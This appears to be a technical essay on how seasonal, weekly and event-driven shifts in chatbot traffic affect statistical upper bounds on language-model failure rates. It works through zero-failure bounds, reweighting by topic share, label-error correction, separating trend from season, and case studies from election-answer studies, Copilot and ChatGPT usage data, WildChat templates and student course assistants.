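# Seasonal and event-driven cycles in language model traffic, and how to bound failure rates through them

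## Failure-rate bounds and the traffic they depend on

A finite test of a language model gives an upper bound on how often its replies go wrong, a value that the true rate stays under with a stated confidence, conventionally 95%. The bound assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests the model will later receive. Requests change with the school calendar, the day of the week, elections, illness and the news, so a bound can be correct for the month in which the tester gathered the prompts and wrong for another month.

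In April, ahead of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported a test of its chatbot, Claude, on 600 prompts modelled on the way people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. By October voters were asking chatbots about registration deadlines and polling places. Researchers at Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put authentic voter questions to seven chatbots. In their October data, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can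 mislead voters* (2026), and Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three.

The October and April figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic checked whether Claude helped with legitimate requests and declined harmful ones, while the October study checked whether the facts in replies were right. A reply can easily pass the first check and fail the second. Anthropic also objected that part of the October study used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers answered that their own comparison with the web version gave similar results. Even if Anthropic had checked facts in April, it would have used the questions and facts current at that time, so applying the result to November would have required further argument.

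### Requests, failures and the traffic mix

A request is one user message and the conversation before it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use much the same unit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they sample individual user turns from ChatGPT's records and report failures per 100,000 turns.

A failure is a reply that breaks a stated safety or accuracy requirement. The requirement has to be defined before failures are counted, because counts made under different requirements are not comparable. The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbot answers to election queries, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. In the study that NPR covered, 5.1% of answers across all questions contained a clear factual error. The two groups used different questions and models, and probably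 different definitions of an error, so readers can infer little about chatbots from the gap between 5% and 40%.

The failure rate is the share of requests in a stated period that end in failure. The traffic mix is the share of requests on each topic in that period.

### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a tester draws *n* requests independently from a model's traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single request passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is large, a clean result would be very surprising. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would still turn up 5% of the time:

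(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A test of 300,000 prompts without a failure therefore puts the failure rate below 1 in 100,000. With 600 prompts and no failures, the bound is 0.5%. That would be the bound for Opus 4.7 if Anthropic had drawn its 600 prompts at random from some body of traffic, but half of them are harmful requests by design, and the traffic in a real week may have a different mix.

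The rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as a good approximation for *n* above 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) attributes the underlying warning that zero observed events do not show zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

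When a test does find failures, the exact bound of Clopper and Pearson is the value of *p* at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. For one failure in 600, the bound is about 0.79%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the bound's true confidence never falls below 95%. This guarantee makes the bound somewhat wider than those from approximate methods.

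*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes the method as exact but often conservative for language model tests. The familiar alternative, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, does not work when there are no failures, which is the case that matters most here. The standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

Published formulas differ in two ways that can mislead. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so zero failures gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. It also repeatedly samples the model's replies to one fixed prompt, so its *p* is the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt. A bound on that chance can be correct without bounding the failure rate over traffic,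 which requires sampling the requests.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) treats it as long established that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials. Under the 3/*n* rule, a bound ten times tighter requires ten times as many prompts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million, and bounding its rate at one in 10 million would take 30 million prompts without a failure.

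All of this assumes that the tester recognises every failure they see. Williams and colleagues made a weaker assumption when they searched about 700,000 sampled items of traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. Under these assumptions, the smallest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000. If they had assumed perfect detection of a single kind, it would have been 3/700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000, so the more cautious assumptions raised the bound nearly sevenfold.

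### What the bound assumes about traffic

The derivation assumes that the draws are independent, which is false if, say, many of the prompts come from one long conversation. It also assumes that every draw comes from the distribution to which the tester means to apply the bound.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make the second assumption explicit in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method bounds a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, and assumes independent draws from a fixed target distribution. They explain that if the probability of failure could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws would carry no information about the next one, and testers could never determine from their results when to stop.

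Real traffic does not change that arbitrarily, and Li and colleagues offer a correction for milder shifts. The tester multiplies each observed failure by the task's frequency in the target traffic divided by its frequency in the test. This works if the ratio is known and stays below a fixed limit. Both conditions are hard to meet for election week. In April nobody knows what share of November's traffic will be voting questions, though one might estimate it from earlier elections. And a question about a candidate who entered the race in August has no counterpart in the April sample, so the tester has no result to reweight.

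Williams and colleagues run into the same limit in practice. They took conversations that earlier models had handled, had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast that model's failure rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the conversations dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and they checked the forecast against real traffic from 12 to 26 March. They list seasonal variation and world events among the things that can make forecasts differ from real failure rates, and they ask readers to treat the forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". The shift from winter to March added a modest amount of error. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test environment had matched the real one perfectly. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one change of season, and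 two weeks in March are an easy test.

### How the overall rate moves

A single identity connects the failure rate to the traffic mix. Write *s*ₖ(*t*) for the share of requests that fall to topic *k* in period *t*, and *f*ₖ(*t*) for the failure rate within that topic. The overall failure rate *F*(*t*) is then

*F*(*t*) = Σₖ *s*ₖ(*t*) · *f*ₖ(*t*)

This is arithmetic and holds for any division into topics, as long as every request falls into exactly one. A developer can estimate the shares from its own records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations by subject without anyone reading them, and that sorted synthetic conversations into the right category 94% of the time. The failure rates within topics are harder to estimate, because a person or an automated system has to judge the replies.

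Take two topics, voting questions and everything else, with invented numbers. Everything else fails 2 times per 100,000 throughout.

| Period | Share of voting questions | Failures per 100,000 voting questions | Failures per 100,000 requests overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1% | 200 | 4.0 |
| Election week, only the shares change | 5% | 200 | 11.9 |
| Election week, only the voting rate changes | 1% | 1,000 | 12.0 |
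| Election week, both change | 5% | 1,000 | 51.9 |

The spring figure is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 2, and the other rows follow in the same way. (The fivefold changes keep the arithmetic easy and are no estimate of a real election.)

The second row is a mix shift, in which each topic keeps its failure rate but people ask more about the one that fails more often. A surge in a topic that fails less often than average would lower the overall rate. The third row is a within-topic change, where the questions, the users or the facts behind one topic have changed. The overall rate alone can't distinguish the two. After a mix shift the spring measurements are still good, and updating each topic's share of traffic is enough to correct the overall rate. Reweighting can't correct for a within-topic change, because the spring measurement for voting is out of date.

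When the two changes happen in the same week, their effects multiply. Each change alone adds about 8 failures per 100,000 requests, but together they add 48. One such week would raise the year's average only from 4.0 to about 4.9 failures per 100,000 requests, assuming equal traffic every week.

In late October, AI tools changed their answers about an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate, made in a clip that was probably altered with AI. Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim when NewsGuard, a group that tracks disinformation, asked about it. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and the tools then cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said little reliable information existed at the time of the first query. A failure rate can't be estimated from a handful of prompts by two different testers, but the example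 shows that answers on one subject can go from wrong to right as better sources appear online. They can presumably also go from right to wrong in the first days of a story.

The model can change too. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in an update of 20 October that ChatGPT now drew on registration, deadline and polling-place information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. The change may well have lowered the failure rate on voting questions, but a bound computed on the spring version describes a system voters were no longer using. Updates also make it harder to tell why failure rates vary. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, but they caution that OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during the same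 weeks, so not all of the variation can be attributed to users.

### Four kinds of time pattern

How well a tester can prepare for a shift in traffic depends on whether the shift repeats and how much notice the tester has. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most detailed public illustration. It classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts.

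Daily and weekly cycles are the easiest to handle. On desktop computers, work and career was the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night. Programming outranked games on weekdays and fell behind at weekends. A test sample drawn on a Tuesday morning will miss the night and weekend traffic, but one that covers every hour of several full weeks will include traffic from each part of these cycles in roughly the right proportions.

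Yearly cycles take longer to detect. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that language learning and science fell in the rankings over the summer while entertainment rose, which is consistent with school holidays. But their data cover only nine months, ending in September, which is too short a period to show that the pattern repeats every year.

Testers know the dates of scheduled events, such as elections and exams, in advance and can write or collect prompts for them. Relationship conversations on Copilot rose around Valentine's Day, which is both a scheduled event and part of a yearly cycle. This overlap doesn't affect planning, which relies on the date. Testers can only partly predict what people will ask that day.

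Testers cannot plan around the date of an unscheduled event, such as an attack, an outbreak or a snap election. The prompts that matter may not exist at the time of the test, because the events they concern have not happened yet.

All four differ from lasting change, because cycles repeat and event surges fade, whereas growth or a new population of users can change the mix permanently. Programming was much more common on Copilot in January 2025 than in September, while society, culture and history became more common over that period. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think this likely reflects both broader habits among existing users and the arrival of less technical ones. They may be right, but comparing one January with one September cannot rule out a seasonal effect. They also report ranks, whereas the identity above needs shares, and a topic's share can double without changing its rank. Growth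 that leaves the mix unchanged does not affect the failure rate, because failures increase in proportion to traffic.

Drawing test prompts from a long window covers every season, but if traffic has changed permanently, the older prompts are out of date and a short, recent window is better. Williams and colleagues chose the longer window, partly because it is robust to seasonality, and later suspected that the most recent traffic would have been a better choice.

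## Finding cycles and surges in usage records

Correcting a bound for a change in the traffic mix requires each topic's share of requests in each period. A company that runs a chatbot gets these shares from its logs by sampling conversations every day, labeling each one by topic, counting total traffic separately and correcting for labeling errors. Finding a cycle in the resulting series is harder, because growth, product launches and automated traffic can all look like seasonal changes.

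### From logs to shares

Finding cycles and surges starts with a random sample of roughly the same size every day, so that estimates for a quiet Sunday are about as precise as those for a busy Tuesday. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations a day.

If a topic's true share on a given day is *s*, its share in a sample of *n* conversations has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a topic with a 1% share, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points at 144,000 conversations a day and 0.3 points at 1,000 a day, roughly the number that Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) drew in a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The smaller sample would contain about ten conversations on the topic, and on about one day in 300 it would contain twice that by chance. A tester watching thirty such topics would see a false doubling about every ten days.

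Samples of conversations and samples of messages give different shares for each type of use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35. With equal numbers of conversations, tutoring would account for more than twice as many messages. Calculating a failure rate per request requires shares of messages, since each request is one user message. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations and then drew one message from each. According to its *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI later switched to sampling messages directly, which changed some of the reported shares.

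Total traffic should be counted separately from the share of each type of use. Chatterji and colleagues took the number of messages per day from complete records and used the sample only for the shares. Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from 451 million to 2,627 million messages a day, while the share of work-related messages fell from 47% to 27%. The number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. The overall failure rate weights work requests by their share, but estimating how many failures people encounter at work requires the number of work messages. Counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process), such as the OpenRouter figures reported by Sherwood News (2025), measure only volume, so they can't supply the shares.

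The daily counts also serve as weights when the tester combines days into a longer period. If *V*(*d*) is the number of requests on day *d*, then topic *k*'s share over a month is

*s*ₖ = Σ *V*(*d*) · *s*ₖ(*d*) / Σ *V*(*d*)

with both sums running over the days of the month. Suppose programming makes up 10% of requests on weekdays and 4% at weekends, and a weekend day has half the traffic of a weekday. A plain average of the seven days gives 8.3%, but the true share for the week is 9%. OpenAI uses daily weights to correct for changes in its logging system as well, because the fraction of messages available for sampling has varied over time. The effect is minor, and no weight exceeds 1.5.

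Language models label the messages. OpenAI's labelling model receives a message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation and picks one of 24 labels, such as "tutoring or teaching". One model should label the whole series, because switching models partway through could make each label's share of messages jump even if users' behaviour hadn't changed.

Even a good labelling model makes enough mistakes to distort the share of a rare topic. Let *a* be the fraction of the topic's requests that get the right label, and *b* the fraction of all other requests that get this label by mistake. The share that appears in the labels, *q*, is then

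*q* = *a* · *s* + *b* · (1 − *s*)

and solving for the true share gives

*s* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the voting example, suppose the true share is 1% in spring and 5% in election week. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 1%, the labeled share rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, less than threefold, while the true share rises fivefold. The correction recovers the true shares, but it is sensitive to *b*. A tester who put *b* at 1.2% would estimate the spring share at 0.8%. With many topics, the tester replaces *a* and *b* with a table of how often each true topic receives each label, then solves for all the shares at once.

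*a* and *b* have to be estimated from hand-labelled conversations, preferably a fresh batch each season, since voters may phrase their questions differently in October than in April. Published studies tend to report Cohen's kappa instead, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Hicke and Tomlinson based their labelling prompts on earlier work that had found kappas of 0.57 for what the user wanted to do and 0.70 for the subject. Kappa combines all topics and both kinds of mistake into one number, so it can't be used for the correction.

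### What the Copilot records show

The Copilot conversations date from 7 January to 25 September 2025. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded anyone signed in through a commercial or educational organisation's account. An automated classifier gave each conversation one of 30 topics and, separately, one of 11 intents, such as learning or seeking advice. The topics included "No Topic" for vague openings such as a greeting. The researchers then ranked the topics from most to least common for each hour, day or month.

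The weekly cycle is the most convincing of their findings because the data span 37 weeks, which gave the pattern many chances to break down. In the August chart, programming and games swapped places so regularly that a reader could identify the weekends from those two lines alone. The daily cycle is also clear. Religion and philosophy rose late at night and stayed high through dawn, while travel rose during the day. On desktop computers, education and science ranked higher in working hours than at night.

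Conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day, but conversations about personal growth and wellness had already increased in the run-up. A tester who prepared only for 14 February would have missed that earlier increase.

The summer fall in language learning and science is weaker evidence because the data cover only one summer, and excluding school accounts has probably weakened any school-year pattern. Entertainment could have risen in the summer rankings only because schoolwork topics fell below it, without any new interest in films or music.

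On phones, health and fitness ranked first at every hour of the day and in every month. The mix was also steadier on phones, where eleven combinations of topic and intent appeared in the monthly top ten, compared with twenty on desktop. A tester would therefore need to refresh desktop prompts more often.

The study covers less than a year and publishes only ranks. The lack of shares seriously limits its use for bounding failure rates, because a rank constrains a share only loosely. If a topic ranks tenth, ten topics have at least its share, so its share cannot exceed 10%. In general, the topic ranked *r* has a share of at most 1/*r*, and the top topic out of 30 has a share of at least 1/30, or 3.3%. Health, the top topic on phones, could therefore have had almost any share above 3.3%.

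### OpenAI's monthly shares

OpenAI publishes actual shares, and over a longer period. Its *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on ChatGPT plans for individuals. Those 27 months include every calendar month at least twice, the minimum for studying a yearly cycle. OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates when it launched the series in February.

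According to the documentation for the first release, each month's figures are based on 100,000 messages. For a topic with a 10% share, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, the same size as the rounding in the published files. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

However, the topics are too broad for most safety questions, because OpenAI merges its 24 labels into seven groups before publication. "Practical guidance" contains tutoring, health and how-to advice, so a summer fall in tutoring could cancel out a rise in health questions. Questions about current events share a group with recipes and shopping. A separate file sorts each month's US messages by work activity, such as "research healthcare issues", using a US government list of 332 activities with the rarer ones merged. These categories are narrower, but they describe tasks at work and have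 no obvious place for a voter's question about a polling station.

Monthly figures also flatten short surges. If voting questions rose from 1% to 5% of requests for one week, their share for the month would be only 1.9%, and traffic from other countries would dilute it further in a worldwide series.

OpenAI's sample excludes some users who matter for safety. It leaves out people who give their age as under 18, who probably have the strongest school-year cycle, and banned accounts, which may well have sent more harmful requests than average. A failure rate reweighted with these shares would describe a somewhat safer population than ChatGPT's actual users.

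### Separating a season from growth

A standard approach is to describe the traffic on a topic as a trend plus a seasonal term:

ln *N*(*t*) = *α* + *β* · *t* + *γ*ₘ + *δ* · *L*(*t*) + noise

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of requests on the topic in month *t*, *α* sets the starting level and *β* is the monthly growth rate. *γ*ₘ is the effect of calendar month *m*, and the twelve effects sum to zero. *L*(*t*) is 0 before a product launch or price change and 1 afterwards, and *δ* is the size of that event's effect. The equation uses logarithms because growth and seasons tend to multiply traffic. For a share *s*, the analyst replaces *N*(*t*) with the odds, *s*/(1 − *s*).

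One year of data is not enough to identify the yearly cycle. Even without any launches, the equation has 13 unknowns (*α*, *β* and eleven month effects, since the twelfth follows from the others), but a year provides only 12 monthly figures. If traffic rises from January to December, steady growth alone and a seasonal rise alone fit the data equally well.

With a second year of records, an analyst can separate growth from seasonal effects, because comparing one July with the next cancels the month effect and leaves twelve months of growth. This still assumes steady growth, and two years repeat each month only once, so an apparent seasonal pattern could be a coincidence. An analyst with only one year of records could assume a simple seasonal shape with fewer unknowns, such as a single smooth wave, but the result would then depend on a shape that the data had not established.

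Growth can hide a summer drop in traffic. ChatGPT's total traffic grew 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025, or about 15.8% a month if the growth was steady. Suppose schoolwork starts at 100 million messages a day in May, grows at this rate, and drops 20% below its trend in July. All other traffic starts at 900 million messages a day and grows at the same rate without seasonal changes. Every figure in this example except the growth rate is invented.

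| Messages per day, in millions | May | July | September | Next May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork if there were no season | 100 | 134 | 180 | 582 |
| Schoolwork in the logs | 100 | 107 | 180 | 582 |
| All other messages | 900 | 1,207 | 1,619 | 5,242 |
| Schoolwork's share of all messages | 10% | 8.2% | 10% | 10% |

Schoolwork messages in July were 20% below their growth trend, but comparing July directly with May hides the drop because the logs contain 7% more of them in July. Daily volume grew 5.8-fold from that May to the next, and steady growth at that rate would have produced 134 million messages a day in July, compared with the 107 million in the logs.

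In this example, the fall shows up immediately in the share, but only because everything grows at the same rate. A topic's share can also decline because other topics are growing faster, as happened to work messages on ChatGPT. Some seasonal falls are large enough to see in message counts despite overall growth. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million US schoolwork messages a week at the term-time peak and more than 180 million a week in summer.

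### Launches, prices and new users

Analysts usually know the dates of launches and price changes, so they can include them in the equation. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Anyone comparing spring with winter could mistake this rise for a seasonal effect. But the share had been climbing throughout the year, so the launch may explain only part of the rise.

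Some of these effects fade. On Copilot, requests to create art and designs held third and fourth place on desktop for two months and then dropped out of the top ten. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think this pattern might reflect public interest in image generation at the time. For such effects, *L*(*t*) should decay after the launch instead of staying at 1.

Price changes alter the mix partly by bringing in different users. An analyst can remove that effect by computing shares separately for free and paying users and combining them in fixed proportions. But if a company cut its student price every September, that company's data alone could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of the start of term.

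New users can change the mix of tasks without any launch or discount. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot tasks between April and September 2024. Individual users barely changed their habits, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that later arrivals used the service differently. The drop could be mistaken for a seasonal change because the period runs from spring through the summer holidays. Chatterji and colleagues found the opposite on ChatGPT, where the share of work messages fell mainly because existing users changed what they asked.

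Following a fixed group of users removes the effect of new arrivals, but the group's usage still has its own trend. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

### Comparing countries with different holidays

Comparing countries with different school calendars can help distinguish school-holiday cycles from the effects of a launch without a second year of data. A launch often reaches the United States and Australia at about the same time, but the long school holiday runs from June to August in the United States and from December to January in Australia.

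Suppose a launch raises schoolwork's share of usage by 10% in both the United States and Australia between May and July, and the holidays cut the American share by 20%. The American share in July is then 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 of its May level, and the Australian share is 1.10 of its May level. Dividing the American figure by the Australian one gives 0.80, the holiday effect with the launch removed. (Australian schools also close for about two weeks around the start of July, so a real comparison would be less clean.) The gap should reverse in January, when American schools are open and most Australian pupils are on holiday, and coincidence is unlikely to explain both results.

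The method assumes that usage in the two countries would have risen and fallen together if they had shared a calendar. This needs checking because adoption is growing unevenly. In the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT use per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere.

OpenAI first published country-by-country figures in August 2026, so outsiders can now attempt such comparisons. But its country map for images and other media covers a whole quarter, and quarters don't line up with school calendars. July to September, for example, combines most of the American summer holiday with the first weeks of the school year.

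### A false surge in WildChat

Outside researchers who need the text of real conversations often use WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Its largest version runs from April 2023 to July 2025, which is long enough to look for yearly cycles. Hicke and Tomlinson used it as a comparison for Bing Copilot and found huge spikes in daily conversations after September 2024.

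To find the cause, they searched for conversations that began with exactly the same 500 characters and counted any opening shared by at least 100 conversations as a template. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of the dataset. The most common, which appeared about 200,000 times, was an instruction to play a chatty character in a group for an online game. Others were instructions to translate recipe data into French or summarise job advertisements. These look like automated scripts repeatedly sending the same instructions with new material attached.

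A script like this distorts every topic's share of traffic. Suppose people send 1,000 requests a day, 20 of them about recipes, and a script adds 500 more recipe requests. The share of recipes jumps from 2% to 35%, and the share of every other topic falls by a third, even though people are asking the same things as before.

The number of distinct internet addresses spiked along with the number of conversations, so counting users instead would not have exposed the problem. The proportion of conversations from returning users was a better clue, because it dropped sharply at the same times. Removing the templates shrank the spikes by more than half, but the remaining counts were still abnormally high, probably because the filter missed scripts with shorter or more varied openings. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore based their main analysis on the data from before September 2024.

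The same problem may affect the study of Australian users by Ma and colleagues. They analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations and found that self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, was generally below 10% until late 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. They suggest that people found more uses for the system as they grew familiar with it, and that changes in the models may have contributed.

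But the entire rise occurred in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded, and the method section describes no filter for templates. WildChat's most common template would plausibly count as small talk or role play. The Australian small-talk conversations also averaged only 1.05 turns, as one would expect from a script that sends a single message and stops. The surge could still be real, though Ma and colleagues warn that the make-up of the dataset may shape their results. Repeating the analysis without the templates would be a good test.

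Whether to include automated requests in the shares depends on which traffic the bound is meant to cover. A developer who wants to bound failures across all requests should include them but treat them as a separate topic, because a script can start or stop overnight. The developer also should not count 200,000 copies of one template as 200,000 independent draws.

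## Student use over the academic year

Student use should give chatbot traffic a yearly cycle, since exams and holidays fall at about the same time each year. Journalists have looked for this cycle in figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many companies' models. Futurism reported in August 2025 that these customers used 97.4 billion tokens with OpenAI's models on 27 May. Their daily average fell 54%, from 79.6 billion tokens in May to 36.7 billion in June. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) reports that usage stayed low through July and was rising again by the end of August. TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* (2025) gives a figure of 78.3 billion tokens for 18 September.

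All three articles describe this as ChatGPT use and link it to the school year. The timing fits reasonably well, but the figures are weak evidence about students.

### Problems with the OpenRouter figures

OpenRouter's customers are largely developers who connect their own software to language models. Its counts don't include students who use ChatGPT's website or app. Some students probably reach OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, for instance by using a study app, but the published totals don't separate them from other users.

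Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of requests. Dange and Lopez (2026), in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, report that a chatbot for one university physics course used 3.15 million tokens in September 2024 and that the resulting text came to about 108,000 words. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 144,000 tokens, less than 5% of the total. If the word count is right, most of the other tokens were probably instructions, reference material and earlier messages that the software sent again with every question. A developer could halve the token count by trimming those instructions, even if the number of users stayed the same.

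Launches and price changes fell in the same months. OpenRouter's customers can switch to a rival's model very easily, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, shortly before the fall. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% on 10 June, which should have pushed usage up. The September figure has a launch inside it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 accounted for 18.7 billion of the 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September. Without it the total would have been 59.6 billion, a quarter below the May average. Some GPT-5 users would otherwise have chosen an older OpenAI model, so the launch explains somewhere between none and 45% of the rise from June's average. (TechRadar's headline speaks of record highs, but the total on 27 May was 24% higher.)

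Futurism also points out that usage dipped at weekends during the school year, but office workers' usage dips then too. In OpenAI's US records, schoolwork messages rise on Sunday evenings, before the school week starts. If students drove the OpenRouter series, usage should therefore be higher on Sundays than on Saturdays, which anyone with the daily counts could check.

Futurism and TechRadar cite research from Rutgers University to support the link with the school calendar. That research is useful evidence about the 36 students it covers, but it can't show who was using OpenRouter in June 2025.

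### The fall in web visits in 2023

The student explanation for summer falls in traffic dates from ChatGPT's first summer. *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023) gave early estimates that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% worldwide and 10.3% in the United States in June 2023. François Chollet, the researcher in the title, attributed the fall to summer vacation. He also argued that rapid adoption hides seasonal falls, so a visible one meant that adoption was stagnating. The first part of that argument is sound, but the stagnation did not last, as ChatGPT's traffic grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025.

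Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* gives revised figures that allow a rough test. US visits fell by 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July, or about 27% in all. Over the same months, the share of users aged 18 to 24 fell from nearly 30% to just under 27%. If each age group's share of visits matched its share of users, then of every 100 visits in April, 30 came from people aged 18 to 24 and 70 from everyone else. By July, those 100 visits had fallen to about 73, with 20 from the younger group and 54 from everyone else (the parts don't add up to 73 because of rounding).

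The younger group's visits fell by a third, as one would expect if students were on holiday. But visits from everyone else fell by almost a quarter, accounting for about 60% of the total decline. OpenAI released a mobile app during the same period, which may have drawn people of all ages away from the website. Similarweb doesn't track users under 18, so the calculation excludes schoolchildren and could understate how much students contributed to the decline.

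Close to 60% of the web audience of Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, was aged 18 to 24, and that share held up well that summer. A tester therefore can't infer a school-year cycle from users' ages alone, because the cycle also depends on what they use the service for.

### Summer 2026

OpenAI's figures for US schoolwork messages are better evidence because they count messages and concern schoolwork specifically. These messages fall by about 280 million a week, or about 60%, from the term-time peak to the summer. Diario TI's *OpenAI cifra en hasta 70 millones las conversaciones semanales de ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the figures come from OpenAI's internal analysis. OpenAI's accompanying chart of schoolwork's hourly share of US messages runs from 5 January to 19 July 2026, so it includes the end of one school year but not the start of the next.

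A 60% fall in schoolwork messages has a much smaller effect on ChatGPT's total traffic. In June 2025, consumers worldwide sent ChatGPT about 18.4 billion messages a week. The 280 million schoolwork messages that disappear in an American summer would be about 1.5% of that, or less if traffic has grown since. School holidays in other countries add to the effect, although they don't all fall at the same time. There is no evidence in these figures that ChatGPT's traffic halves in June, as OpenAI's token volume on OpenRouter did.

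The worldwide topic shares for 2026 may reflect the school year. Writing fell to 20.6% of messages in August and recovered to 21.4% in September, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). OpenAI now samples a million messages a month for this series, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the 0.8-point rise. Students returning to school could explain it, but so could office workers returning from holiday. Among work messages, the share seeking information was about 12% or less in every month up to July, then rose to 13.9% in August and 15.2% in September, so something besides the school calendar was also changing in those months.

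Total usage is even less informative. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) cites an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that sessions with six AI assistants grew by 19% between January and September 2026. Growth of that size could easily hide a dip in June or July, and comparing January with September skips the summer.

### Logs from known students

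Researchers studying a course assistant don't have to guess who its users are. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant used in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. The logs cover 589 users, 12,060 conversations and more than 20,000 questions. The number of questions rose over the semester and typically peaked before midterm and final exams. Students in operating systems, the most advanced of the three courses, asked little for most of the semester, then sent more than 600 questions at their peak. Liu and colleagues also report a clear dip during "Fall break", but the data are from spring, so they presumably mean spring break.

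Liu and colleagues also counted wrong answers in these logs, which is rare in this literature. They checked 200 randomly chosen conversations from each course and found errors in 2.17% of the replies, or about 13 in 600. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4% for the whole semester, with each course weighted equally. They did not publish the errors by week, so an instructor can't tell from the bound whether the assistant was less reliable in the days before an exam, when students depended on it most.

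The physics chatbot at the University of Texas at Arlington had a sharper peak. Dange and Lopez counted 19 requests on 8 September 2024 and 16 on 12 September, both probably related to homework. They counted 57 around 20 September, during the quantum mechanics module, and 92 on 26 September, the day of the first exam. This is one exam in one course, and a few anxious students could produce most of a peak that size. Dange and Lopez also grouped 344 of the September messages by subject, and the largest group, with 130 messages, was mainly small talk with the chatbot.

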